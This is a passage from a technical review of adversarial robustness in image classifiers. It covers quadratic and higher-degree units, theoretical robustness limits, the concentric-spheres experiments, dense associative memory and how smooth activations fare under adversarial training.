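Jumps inside the network can also bring the decision boundary closer to an image. If the sign of the sum in the five-unit example determined the label, raising unit 3 by 0.02 would change the label under k-WTA but not under ReLU. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that jumps in real k-WTA networks create adversarial examples in regions that an ordinary network classifies correctly and confidently.

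Neither thermometer encoding nor k-WTA kept any accuracy at the full CIFAR-10 budget without adversarial training. With it, thermometer encoding kept 30% and k-WTA kept 0.16%, so this accuracy can be credited to the training. Adversarially trained networks without jumps kept more, 47% in Athalye and colleagues' tests and 43.6% in Xiao and colleagues' own, although the second figure comes from weaker attacks.

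Discontinuities can weaken adversarial training by making the attack that generates its training examples less effective. For thermometer encoding, a designer could generate the examples with BPDA instead. For k-WTA, the attack that worked runs the network about two million times per image, which is far too many to repeat for every image throughout training.

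## Quadratic and higher-degree units

A network can also be made less linear without any jumps, by using units that respond to squares or products of their inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues tried models with quadratic inhibition, but every one with enough inhibition to resist attack had a high training error under stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a few training examples. They didn't report how high the errors were, how much inhibition was enough, or how many models they tried.

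Quadratic inhibition means subtracting a term that grows with the square of the input. The exponent of a Gaussian RBF unit contains one:

−β‖x − μ‖² = 2βμ·x − β‖x‖² − β‖μ‖²

Here 2βμ·x is an ordinary weighted sum and −β‖x‖² is the inhibition. For a single input z, the response 2z − z² rises to 1 at z = 1, returns to 0 at z = 2 and falls to −80 at z = 10, whereas a linear unit's response would keep rising.

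Goodfellow and colleagues didn't explain why training failed, but one plausible reason is that squares compound from layer to layer. Ten layers of squaring units, with no constants added, compute a polynomial of degree 1,024. Raising every input by 10% then multiplies the output by about 10⁴², and lowering every input by 10% divides it by about 10⁴⁷. Gradients grow and shrink by similar factors. A single quadratic layer avoids this problem and is simple enough to analyse exactly.

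### Limits for linear and quadratic classifiers

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) disagree with the 2014 diagnosis in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*. They attribute adversarial vulnerability to a classifier's low flexibility relative to the difficulty of its task, and support this with upper limits on the robustness of two families of classifier. They measure robustness, ρ, as the average Euclidean length of the smallest perturbation that changes a classifier's answer.

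Consider a linear classifier with score w·x and two equally common classes. An input's distance from the boundary is |w·x|/‖w‖. If the classifier makes no mistakes, scores are positive in one class and negative in the other, so the average distance is half the gap between the two classes' average scores, divided by ‖w‖. That gap is w·(m₁ − m₋₁), where m₁ and m₋₁ are the average inputs of the two classes. It can't exceed ‖w‖ times the distance between the averages, and therefore

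ρ ≤ ½‖m₁ − m₋₁‖

This limit holds no matter how the classifier was trained. It is looser for classifiers that make more mistakes, since one that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust but useless as a classifier. The averages of two classes can be close together even when people can easily tell the classes apart. For instance, if objects appear in many positions and orientations, the average image of each class is a similar blur.

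A quadratic classifier has the score xᵀAx, a weighted sum of squares and products of pixels. Its limit depends on the matrices C₁ and C₋₁, whose entries are the average products xᵢxⱼ within each class. For equally common classes and no mistakes, it is

ρ ≤ √(2K‖C₁ − C₋₁‖_*)

The nuclear norm ‖·‖_* is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and here it measures the total difference between the classes' pixel correlations. The constant K limits how lopsided the classifier may be, and is 1 if the score can curve upwards and downwards equally strongly.

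The square root comes from the score's curvature. Moving a distance r in the direction where the score curves most strongly towards the other label changes the score by at least an amount proportional to r², so changing the label of an image with score s takes a distance of at most about √s. When two classes have almost the same average image but very different correlations between pixels, an accurate linear classifier must be easy to fool, but the limit doesn't rule out a robust quadratic classifier.

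### Vertical and horizontal lines

Fawzi and colleagues illustrate the difference with 2 × 2-pixel images that each contain one vertical or one horizontal line. They add a small amount a to every pixel if the line is vertical and subtract it if the line is horizontal, so images with vertical lines are slightly brighter. Let x₁ and x₂ be the top and bottom pixels on the left, and x₃ and x₄ those on the right.

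No linear classifier can recognise the orientation of the line, so it has to rely on brightness. The most robust one checks whether the four pixels add up to more than 2. With a = 0.05, vertical images add up to 2.2 and horizontal ones to 1.8, so the classifier gets every unperturbed image right. But darkening each pixel of a vertical image by 0.05 brings the total down to the threshold. This perturbation has a Euclidean length of 0.1, which is the limit for linear classifiers.

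The quadratic classifier uses the score

x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₄ = (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃)

The factored form shows how it works. Each factor compares two diagonally opposite pixels, so any brightness shared by the whole image cancels out.

| Line | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₁ − x₄ | x₂ − x₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical, left | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vertical, right | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
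| Horizontal, top | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Horizontal, bottom | −0.05 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.95 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

To fool this classifier, an attacker has to bring one of the factors to zero. For the vertical line on the left, the smallest perturbation that does this darkens x₂ by 0.5 and brightens x₃ by 0.5, and has length 0.71. The resulting image has one bright corner, one dark corner and two grey ones, so a person couldn't tell which way the line runs either. If perturbations are measured by the largest change to any pixel, the quadratic classifier withstands perturbations ten times as large as the linear one does.

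However, the advantage doesn't depend on curved units. If u and v are the two factors, |u + v| − |u − v| always has the same sign as uv, and two ReLU units can compute each absolute value. A network of four ReLU units therefore has the same decision boundary as the quadratic classifier and the same robustness. Both do well because they compare the right pixels, which no single weighted sum can do.

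### Room for robustness

An upper limit on robustness rules out anything higher but doesn't guarantee that a classifier reaches it. With a limit of 0.87, a classifier could withstand perturbations of 0.8 or fail at 0.03. As with the ReLU networks discussed earlier, training doesn't necessarily find the most robust classifier in a family.

Fawzi and colleagues tested this on support vector machines, which are trained to find the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. The machines had to distinguish handwritten 4s from 5s in one task and aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10 in the other. Every image was scaled to a Euclidean length of 1, so a perturbation of length 0.08 is 8% of the image's length.

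| Classifier | Digits, test error | Digits, smallest fooling change | Photographs, test error | Photographs, smallest fooling change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 0.04 |
| Degree 2 | 1.0% | 0.19 | 15.3% | 0.03 |
| Degree 3 | 0.6% | 0.24 | 15.0% | 0.04 |
| Gaussian RBF, wide | 1.1% | 0.16 | 16.0% | 0.04 |
| Gaussian RBF, narrow | 0.5% | 0.32 | 13.1% | 0.06 |

On the digits, fooling the quadratic classifier took more than twice the perturbation that fooled the linear one, and fooling the cubic classifier took three times as much as the linear one. Both were also more accurate than the linear one. On the photographs, the quadratic classifier was more accurate than the linear one but slightly easier to fool.

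The attack was a gradient-based search that isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation for a nonlinear classifier. Some of the improvement on digits could therefore be due to a less successful search. Poor search can't explain the results on photographs, where the attack found very small perturbations for every classifier.

The theoretical limit for quadratic classifiers was 1.4 on the digits and 0.87 on the photographs, far above the measured values of 0.19 and 0.03. It was too loose to be informative. An attacker can always replace an image with the nearest one from the other class, which changes the answer of any classifier that labels both correctly. The average distance to that image was only 0.72 for digits and 0.39 for photographs, so the quadratic limit ruled out nothing that this simple argument hadn't already ruled out. (For classifiers that make no mistakes, a slightly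 more careful proof halves the quadratic limit, but this still leaves it close to those distances.)

To remedy the failure on photographs, the researchers suggest either using a more flexible family of classifiers or finding a better way to train the existing ones. They tested the effect of flexibility in convolutional networks with ReLU units, trained on CIFAR-10 until each had an error rate of about 35%. Adding a second layer made the networks considerably harder to fool, but a third added little. Using more feature maps, which widens a layer, had almost no effect. Two much deeper networks trained on ImageNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19, still failed under perturbations of about 0.3% of the image's length, despite their great flexibility.

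### Two concentric spheres

Real images make it hard to tell whether a network fails because of its units, its training data or the task. Gilmer, Metz, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, used an artificial task with a known solution. The inputs are points in 500 dimensions, half on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a concentric sphere of radius 1.3. The network has to say which sphere a point is on.

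Their quadratic network has one hidden layer of 1,000 units with the activation σ(x) = x². It adds up the squares, multiplies the total by a number w and adds a negative constant b. In symbols, the score is w‖Wx‖² + b, where W holds the first-layer weights. A rotation of the axes removes all the products of different coordinates. If z is the rotated input, dividing the score by |b| gives

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² − 1

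The decision boundary is the ellipsoid where the weighted squares sum to 1, and each αᵢ determines how far the ellipsoid extends along one axis.

This makes it possible to check for adversarial examples without running an attack. On the inner sphere the squares zᵢ² add up to 1, so the weighted sum is an average of the αᵢ and stays at or below 1 everywhere if and only if no αᵢ exceeds 1. On the outer sphere the squares add up to 1.69, so every αᵢ must be at least 1/1.69, or about 0.59, to keep the sum at or above 1. The network classifies every point on both spheres correctly if all 500 values are between 0.59 and 1, and misclassifies some points if even one value is outside that range.

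Gilmer and colleagues first trained the network on fresh random points at every step, about 50 million in all. All 500 values ended up in the allowed range, so the network had no adversarial examples on the spheres. They then trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on the same number of points. It made no mistakes on 20 million random test points, but an attack that moved along the sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest pair in a sample of 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

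The quadratic network had a large advantage here because the right boundary is a sphere, which it can represent exactly. A ReLU network has to build a curved surface from flat pieces. The researchers chose the quadratic network because it suited the problem. On photographs, nobody knows the shape of the right boundary, and there's no reason to expect an ellipsoid to fit it.

In this task, "no adversarial examples" also refers only to points on the two spheres. If one αᵢ is 0.99, the boundary passes within about 0.005 of the inner sphere along that axis. An attacker who is allowed to leave the sphere can cross the boundary there with a tiny perturbation, though the resulting point belongs to neither class.

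### A million points were not enough

When Gilmer and colleagues trained the same quadratic network on a fixed set of one million points, it again made no mistakes on 20 million random test points, but most of the αᵢ were outside the allowed range. The paper's text reports 325 of 500 outside the range and an estimated error rate of about 10⁻²⁰, while the histogram caption gives 394 and 10⁻¹¹. The figures may come from different training runs. Both error rates use a Gaussian approximation that is rough for such rare events, but the network was almost never wrong on random points and still had adversarial examples.

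For example, suppose half the αᵢ are 1.2 and the other half are 0.4, so that every one is wrong. A random point on the inner sphere has close to half of its squared length along each group of axes, so the errors cancel and its weighted sum is about 0.8, well below 1. A mistake requires 75% of the squared length to lie along the axes with the larger values, which happens for only about one random point in 10¹⁷. But an attacker can get there from a typical point by moving 0.26 along the sphere toward those axes, while two random points are usually about 1.4 apart.

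The researchers also started training from a perfect solution, with the weights set so that every αᵢ was in the allowed range. The average loss on test points fell further, but adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps. The loss falls as the network becomes more confident about typical points, so it can improve even while individual αᵢ drift out of range.

This failure differs from the one Goodfellow and colleagues reported. Gradient descent fit the training data without difficulty, but the network was still easy to fool because the training data and loss did not constrain all 500 values tightly enough.

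Gilmer and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every kind of network on this task. If a network misclassifies a fraction μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The proof uses isoperimetry. The arrangement that keeps errors as far as possible from everything else is a single round cap, and in high dimensions even a cap with a tiny share of the sphere's area comes close to most points. With 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% allows an average distance of at most 0.10. Doubling the distance to about 0.21 requires an error rate of about one in a million.

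They trained 60 networks on varying numbers of training points to compare with this limit. A third were quadratic, a third were small ReLU networks and a third were eight-layer ReLU networks. Whenever they could measure the error rate, the distance to the nearest error was close to the theoretical maximum for all three designs. At a given error rate, the quadratic networks were therefore about as easy to fool as the ReLU networks. The quadratic units helped only by making an error rate of exactly zero possible.

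Finding adversarial examples on the spheres could still require many queries from an outsider. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) consider an attacker who knows how a network was trained but not on which points, and can only submit inputs and see the labels. They ask how many labels this attacker needs to fool the network on half as many inputs as someone with full access could. For the quadratic network, they argue that this number grows at least in proportion to the dimension, d. They expect about d² labels to be enough, because roughly d² numbers describe an ellipsoid. In 500 dimensions, that is 250,000 labels, up to a constant factor.

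Głuch and Urbanke proved the lower figure only for a simplified case in which the errors form a single cap. Extending it to a real quadratic network depends on conjectures. Even if the conjectures are right, the need for queries gives little lasting protection, because an attacker who has worked out the ellipsoid can attack any point without further queries.

### Dense associative memory

Some researchers have gone well beyond squares. The best-known design comes from a model of memory that John Hopfield introduced in 1982. Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, explains how it works. A Hopfield network has N units, each with the value +1 or −1, and stores patterns of such values. The overlap m between the network's state and a stored pattern is 1 if they match completely and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The network assigns each state an energy

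E = −(N/2)(m₁² + m₂² + … )

with one term for each stored pattern. Its units update one at a time, and no update raises the energy. If the network starts from a damaged copy of a pattern, it can settle into the original. In one simulation by Dehghani, a network of 400 units stored 18 patterns and recovered one of them completely after 28% of its values had been flipped.

Dense associative memory replaces the square with a higher power n. In a network of 400 units, an unrelated pattern typically has an overlap of about 0.05. Squaring that overlap gives 0.0025 and cubing it gives 0.000125, so a higher power makes unrelated patterns interfere much less with the right one.

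In *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, Krotov and Hopfield (2017) turned this into a classifier for MNIST. Their network has 784 units for pixels, 10 for the digit classes and 2,000 learned memories. Each memory compares its weights with the image and the class units to produce a number s, and responds with max(0, s)ⁿ. To score a digit, the network switches that digit's unit on and adds up the responses of all the memories, then does the same with the unit off. The difference determines the digit's score.

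They trained networks with powers of 2, 3, 20 and 30. At low powers, most memories learned features shared by several digits, such as parts of strokes, while at high powers most came to resemble whole digits. Arithmetic helps explain this change. Suppose one memory has a response of 1 before the power is applied and 100 others have 0.8. With a power of 2, the others add up to 64 and far outweigh the best match. With a power of 30, they add up to only 0.12, so the best match almost entirely determines the output, and the network behaves much like a classifier that uses the nearest stored example.

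Training succeeded at every power. Test error was 1.51% for n = 2, 1.44% for n = 3, 1.61% for n = 20 and 1.80% for n = 30. The n = 30 network, the most nonlinear, was slightly less accurate than the others but had no training difficulties comparable to those reported in 2014. This is good evidence that gradient descent can train high-degree units in a shallow network.

### Testing the higher powers

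Krotov and Hopfield attacked each network by following the gradient from a test image towards the network's second choice of digit, until the image reached the boundary between the first and second choices. In their published examples, the altered images for n = 2 and n = 3 looked like the originals with some speckled noise. For n = 30, they looked like a blend of two digits, or like the original with a faint second digit on top. This suggests that a person would also find the n = 30 images ambiguous, though Krotov and Hopfield didn't test this on people.

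They then tested each network on the images made on the others. The network with n = 30 correctly classified 97% of the images that had fooled the networks with n = 2 and n = 3. Many images made on the n = 30 network also fooled the low-power ones, which Krotov and Hopfield consider acceptable because those images really combine two digits.

A further test started from random noise and changed it until a network confidently classified it as a particular digit. The low-power networks classified meaningless speckle as digits. The n = 2 network gave its own speckle images an average confidence of 98.5%, while the n = 20 and n = 30 networks had about 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes. The images made using the n = 30 network looked like plausible handwritten digits.

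These results are encouraging, but the robust accuracy of the n = 30 network is still unknown. The attack on it always succeeded, by design, and Krotov and Hopfield didn't measure how large the changes were or look for the smallest change that would work. They followed the gradient of one digit's score, which leads to the boundary but not necessarily to its nearest point. One path to the boundary passes through ambiguous, blended digits, but a shorter path through speckle might also exist.

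The 97% figure is limited in a different way, because each transferred image was only one small step past the boundary of the network it was made on. A network with a slightly more distant boundary will classify such an image correctly even if it is almost as easy to fool. But these images did transfer between the n = 2 and n = 3 networks, so their failure to transfer at n = 30 probably reflects a real difference in what the network learned. A harder test would have enlarged the perturbations before transferring them, as Szegedy and colleagues did in 2013.

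The missing standard experiments are PGD with a fixed budget and restarts, an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation, and an attack without gradients. The gradient-free attack is particularly important because, with n = 30, a memory with half the response of another has a slope about half a billion times smaller. The gradient at an image therefore carries almost no information about memories that could become important after a modest change to the image.

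Krotov and Hopfield suggest using a high-power network to screen inputs for a more accurate conventional network, rejecting those on which the high-power network has low confidence. They also did not try an adaptive attack, in which the attacker would look for an image that the conventional network misclassifies and the high-power network accepts.

Krotov and Hopfield also tried the simplest version of the idea, replacing the ReLUs in an ordinary network with higher powers of ReLU. These networks resisted adversarial examples better than ReLU networks but less well than dense associative memories. They conclude that changing the activation is not enough and that other parts of their training method also matter. They gave no figures for this comparison.

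### Guarantees for recall

In *Algorithmic Analysis of Dense Associative Memory*, Gaikwad (2026) analyzes how much interference a dense associative memory can withstand while it recalls a stored pattern. The attacker and the network take turns, with the attacker flipping up to a fraction ρ of the N values and the network updating each unit once on average. Unlike an attack on an image classifier, which changes all the values slightly, this attack completely reverses a limited number of them.

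Earlier mathematical work on these networks mostly assumed random patterns and infinitely many units. Gaikwad gives conditions for a finite network with any set of sufficiently distinct patterns. With p stored patterns, the theorem states that recall succeeds if

ρ < ½(1/n − 2(n − 1)p/Nⁿ⁻¹)

The proof in the appendix supports only a stricter limit, equal to the original limit multiplied by 1 − γ, where γ is the overlap between the starting state and the target. The table compares both limits with experiments at n = 3 that started from an overlap of 0.6. The measured threshold is the value of ρ at which recall succeeded about half the time.

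| Units | Stored patterns | Limit in the theorem | Limit the proof supports | Measured threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,250 | 15.7% | 6.3% | 16% |
| 500 | 2,500 | 14.7% | 5.9% | 14% |
| 500 | 5,000 | 12.7% | 5.1% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 15.7% | 6.3% | 18% |

In two of the four cases, the theorem's limit is higher than the measured threshold, which couldn't happen if the theorem were correct and its conditions held. The conditions probably didn't hold for the smaller networks. They require any state with an overlap of 0.6 with its target to have a smaller overlap with every other pattern. With 500 units, some pairs of stored patterns had an overlap of about 0.23. Flipping a fifth of the values in one pattern, all at positions where the two differ, gives a state with an overlap of 0.6 with that pattern and about 0.63 with the other. The stricter limit is below the measured threshold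 in all four cases.

An attacker who chose the most vulnerable units did no better than one who chose partly at random. Gaikwad takes this to mean that recall depends mainly on how far the state is from the stored pattern. A high power n doesn't improve the guarantee, since the limit can never exceed 1/(2n), which is 16.7% for n = 3 and 1.7% for n = 30. Higher powers let the network store far more patterns. They may well also make recall more robust in practice, but this theorem doesn't prove that.

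Experiments with real images show that recall depends heavily on how distinct the stored patterns are. Gaikwad reduced CIFAR-10 photographs to black and white and stored them in a network with n = 3. With 10 photographs, recall from a corrupted copy succeeded at least 97% of the time. With 100, it succeeded 15% to 53% of the time, depending on the amount of corruption, and with 1,000, almost never. Recall of MNIST digits was perfect even with 1,000 images, but this result means little because the method of reducing them to two values had made them nearly identical.

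### How high a power is needed

Results with Min and Vidal's polynomial ReLU, which raises the ReLU's output to a power p, suggest that a modest power may be enough. In the earlier example, with cluster centres at right angles and 100 clusters in the other class, squaring the responses raised the size of the smallest perturbation that fooled the network from about 0.1 to 0.71.

The same calculation works for other powers. If the other class has k clusters and p is between 1 and 2, the smallest perturbation that works has length

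1/√(1 + k^(2/p − 1))

For powers above 2, the attacker no longer gains by spreading the perturbation over several clusters. The best attack moves straight towards a single centre, which takes a perturbation of 0.71.

| Clusters in the other class | p = 1 (ReLU) | p = 1.5 | p = 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.71 |

Squaring is therefore enough to stop small responses from adding up in this model. No classifier could do better in every case. Two centres at right angles are 1.41 apart, so if they belong to different classes, the boundary of any classifier that labels both correctly must pass within 0.71 of at least one of them.

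Higher powers may still help during training, since Min and Vidal conjecture that units with powers of about 3 or more find individual cluster centres.

The assumption that centres are at right angles is strong for photographs. In Gaikwad's black-and-white versions of CIFAR-10, pairs of images had an average overlap of 0.16, about five times the average for random patterns, and the most similar pair had an overlap of 0.85. If two centres from different classes overlapped that much, they would be 0.55 apart. For any classifier that labelled both correctly, whatever power its units used, a perturbation of size 0.28 could then make it mislabel at least one of them.

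## Curved activations under adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained networks used ordinary ReLU units and were more robust than most of the designs described so far. Other researchers have since asked whether a different activation would have done better. They take networks that differ only in their activation, train them against the same attack, and then test them with a stronger one.

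Most of these comparisons replace ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 when its input crosses zero, with a smooth activation, whose slope changes gradually. An activation's peak curvature is the largest absolute value of its second derivative, or the fastest rate at which its slope changes. ReLU's peak curvature counts as infinite because of the jump.

### Better gradients during training

Adversarial training uses the gradient with respect to the pixels to turn a training image into an adversarial example, then uses the gradient with respect to the weights to update the network. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2020) argues that the jump in ReLU's derivative at zero degrades both gradients. A ReLU unit whose weighted sum is −0.05 passes back no gradient, even if a tiny change to the image would switch it on.

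They tested this with ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on ImageNet photographs with a budget of 4/255. The training attack took one step, and the test attack was PGD with 200 steps. The networks always used ReLU to compute their outputs, but in some of them backpropagation replaced ReLU's slope with

1/(1 + e^(−10z))

which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. At z = −0.05, it gives 0.38 instead of 0.

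| Where the smooth slope replaced ReLU's | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| In making adversarial examples | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| In updating the weights | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| In both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

All four networks have the same piecewise-linear units when they classify an image, so the 3.9-point gain comes from training, not from any change in what the network can represent.

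The smooth slope also made the one-step attack stronger, reducing an ordinarily trained network's accuracy to 12.9%, compared with 16.9% using ReLU's own slope. Adding computation to training worked less well than improving the gradients. Training with a two-step attack raised robust accuracy by only 0.6 points, and training for twice as long lowered it by 1.8 points.

### Smooth activations throughout the network

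Xie and colleagues then used smooth activations to compute the outputs as well. Clean accuracy hardly changed, and robust accuracy rose further.

| Activation | Output for z > 0 | Output for z < 0 | Peak curvature | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | z | 0 | infinite | 33.0% |
| Sharp softplus | ln(1 + e^(10z))/10 | same formula | 2.5 | 38.7% |
| SmoothReLU | z − ln(αz + 1)/α | 0 | α (learned, initially 400) | 40.3% |
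| ELU | z | e^z − 1 | 1 | 41.1% |
| Swish, or SiLU | z/(1 + e^(−z)) | same formula | 0.5 | 42.3% |

SmoothReLU is flat below zero, like ReLU, so the improvement doesn't depend on responding to negative inputs. A test with ELU gives more direct evidence that the jump in slope at zero matters. Doubling ELU's negative part, which makes the slope jump from 2 to 1, reduced robust accuracy to 33.2%. When the doubled part was also stretched to keep the slope continuous, robust accuracy fell by only 0.5 points.

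The PGD results look sound. Accuracy with Swish fell from 48.7% after 5 steps to 42.7% after 50 and 42.3% after 200, so the attack had almost levelled off. Accuracy dropped by more than 25 points when the perturbation budget doubled to 8/255, and it reached zero at 16/255. Xie and colleagues didn't run AutoAttack on ImageNet, but if ReLU's gradients are worse, PGD is more likely to have overestimated the ReLU network's robustness than the smooth networks'.

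Changing the activation improved robustness more than making the network much deeper. A 152-layer ReLU network kept 39.4% accuracy under attack, less than the 50-layer network with Swish. The largest network trained, EfficientNet-L1, used Swish and had 82.2% clean accuracy and 58.6% under PGD.

On CIFAR-10 the results were mixed. With ResNet-18 under AutoAttack, softplus beat ReLU by 2.3 points and GELU beat it by 0.7. (GELU multiplies z by the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z.) But Swish and ELU did worse than ReLU, and their training errors were 4.1 and 10.6 points higher. The best activation on ImageNet therefore fit the CIFAR-10 training images less well than ReLU did. Xie and colleagues suspected that Swish and ELU needed different training settings, but left the question open.

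### Between a straight line and ReLU

Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied the activation more systematically. One of their families is

f(z) = z/(1 + e^(−αz))

With α = 0, the activation is the straight line z/2, so a network built from such units is a linear classifier. With α = 1 it is Swish, and as α grows it approaches ReLU. Its peak curvature is α/2.

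| α | Peak curvature | Output at −1 | Output at −0.1 | Output at 0.1 | Output at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.050 | 0.050 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.27 | −0.048 | 0.052 | 0.73 |
| 14 | 7 | 0.00 | −0.020 | 0.080 | 1.00 |
| infinite (ReLU) | infinite | 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 1 |

They also used softplus with adjustable sharpness, whose peak curvature is α/4, and a third family whose peak curvature is α. For each family, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with α from 1 to 50 and tested them with AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. Robust accuracy differed considerably between the three families at the same α, but when it was plotted against peak curvature, the three curves nearly coincided up to about 15. Robust accuracy was highest when peak curvature was between 4 and 10.

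The next table compares the family above, at its best setting, with standard activations. All the networks used the same adversarial training method.

| Activation | Peak curvature | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELU | 1 | 78.39% | 43.11% |
| Swish (α = 1) | 0.5 | 82.53% | 48.08% |
| ReLU | infinite | 85.23% | 51.37% |
| GELU | 0.8 | 84.88% | 51.69% |
| Same formula as Swish, α = 14 | 7 | 87.24% | 54.79% |

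The best setting scored 3.4 points higher than ReLU and 6.7 points higher than Swish, and it had higher clean accuracy than either. The low scores for Swish and ELU agree with what Xie and colleagues found on CIFAR-10.

Yu, Su and Zhu trained each setting only once, because adversarial training takes a lot of computation, and they warn that the results may vary between runs. The shape of the curve is more reliable than any single point on it, since about 45 of the runs had peak curvatures between 4 and 10. The exact gain is less certain, because picking the best of many single runs tends to overstate it. The peak was in the same range for a larger network, two other adversarial training methods and CIFAR-100.

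Robust accuracy therefore rises and then falls as the activation changes from a straight line to ReLU, so ranking these activations by linearity doesn't rank them by robust accuracy. Peak curvature alone isn't enough either, because ELU and GELU have similar peak curvatures but their robust accuracies differ by 8.6 points.

### The same functions from different settings

Yu, Su and Zhu suggest that too little curvature limits what a network can express. But two settings of their formula can represent exactly the same functions, as long as neither α is zero. If the subscript gives the value of α, then

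f₁₄(z) = f₁(14z)/14

because both sides equal z/(1 + e^(−14z)). To turn a network with α = 14 into a Swish network with identical outputs, multiply everything that enters each unit's weighted sum by 14 and divide the unit's output by 14. Weights can absorb both factors. The two networks then have the same decision boundary and the same adversarial examples.

The setting must therefore affect which function training finds. Training usually starts from weights of a standard size, and weight decay penalizes larger ones, so a Swish network may never get close to its sharper version. The strength of weight decay could then change which activation does best. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022) describes an earlier study of training settings, which found that adversarial training benefits from stronger weight decay than ordinary training does, and that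 a smooth activation was more robust than ReLU.

For curvatures above 10, Yu, Su and Zhu argue for a different explanation: very curved activations lead training to sharp minima, where small changes to the weights raise the loss quickly, and networks at such minima generalise less well. Their measure of sharpness was lowest when peak curvature was between 4 and 10, but they measured it on networks trained without adversarial examples, so it doesn't directly explain the robust accuracies. The measure also depends on the scale of the weights. Multiplying a weight by 14 and compensating elsewhere divides the loss's second derivative with respect to that weight by 196 without changing the network's output.

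### Comparisons that disagree

Other results don't fit the recommended peak curvature of 4 to 10. On ImageNet, Swish (peak curvature 0.5) beat the sharp softplus (2.5). On CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues compared ReLU with ordinary softplus, whose peak curvature is 0.25. Softplus raised the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 46.89% to 49.79%. With TRADES, it barely changed robust accuracy (50.53%, against 50.84% for ReLU) but raised clean accuracy by nearly two percentage points. The best curvature may depend on the training method and the dataset, or on the size of the weights.

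Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RCR-AF*, report that their new activation beat ReLU, GELU and Swish under AutoAttack. Its formula is

ln(1 + e^(−αz))/α + z = ln(1 + e^(αz))/α

so it is softplus with adjustable sharpness, plus a limit on the size of its input. The two papers share three authors, so this isn't independent support for the 2026 result. The 2025 paper also explains the benefit differently, with a theoretical limit on the network's capacity that keeps falling as α grows. On its own, that explanation would not predict a decline in robust accuracy at high curvature.

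Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025) come closest to contradicting the case for smooth activations. In *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, they compared eleven activations in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using three kinds of adversarial training examples and two learning-rate schedules, and concluded that ReLU was usually the best choice. Most of the others could beat ReLU on clean or robust accuracy, but not on both.

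But they measured robustness with FGSM, and their test procedure adds random noise to the adversarial images. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, more than three times the attack's budget of 0.031, and can disrupt perturbations that weren't designed to withstand it. An adaptive attacker would average the gradient over many noisy copies to account for the noise. This comparison is therefore weak evidence about how the activations would rank under AutoAttack.

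Differences between activations are also small compared with the range of results on RobustBench, which ranks CIFAR-10 networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Carlini's *Initial Query* reproduces its table from around 2024. The top two networks had robust accuracies of 71.07% and 70.69%, about 16 points above the best network in the 2026 comparison, and clean accuracies of about 93%. Both were much larger than ResNet-18 and were trained with 50 million additional synthetic images. The table lists each network's architecture but not its activation, so we can't tell from it how much the activation contributed.

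### Robust networks are closer to linear

An activation function's curvature is different from the curvature of the loss around an image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) measured the loss's curvature in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* by comparing the loss gradient at an image with the gradient a short distance away. The distance matters because a ReLU network's scores are linear except where units switch on or off.

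Further training on adversarial examples sharply reduced the curvature of an ordinarily trained ResNet-18's loss on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 4/255.

| Network | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After adversarial training | 61.0% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

FGSM works best when the loss is close to linear. On the ordinary network, it failed on more than a third of the images, although nearly all of them had adversarial examples. The adversarially trained network had fewer adversarial examples within the budget, but FGSM found most of them and was almost as effective as PGD.

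To see why low curvature might help, suppose a two-class classifier has a loss of 0.1 on an image and makes a mistake when the loss reaches 0.69. If the loss has slope g and constant curvature ν in the direction of the attack, a perturbation of length r raises it by gr + ½νr². The table gives the smallest r that causes a mistake.

| Slope g | ν = 0 | ν = 10 | ν = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
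| 1 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

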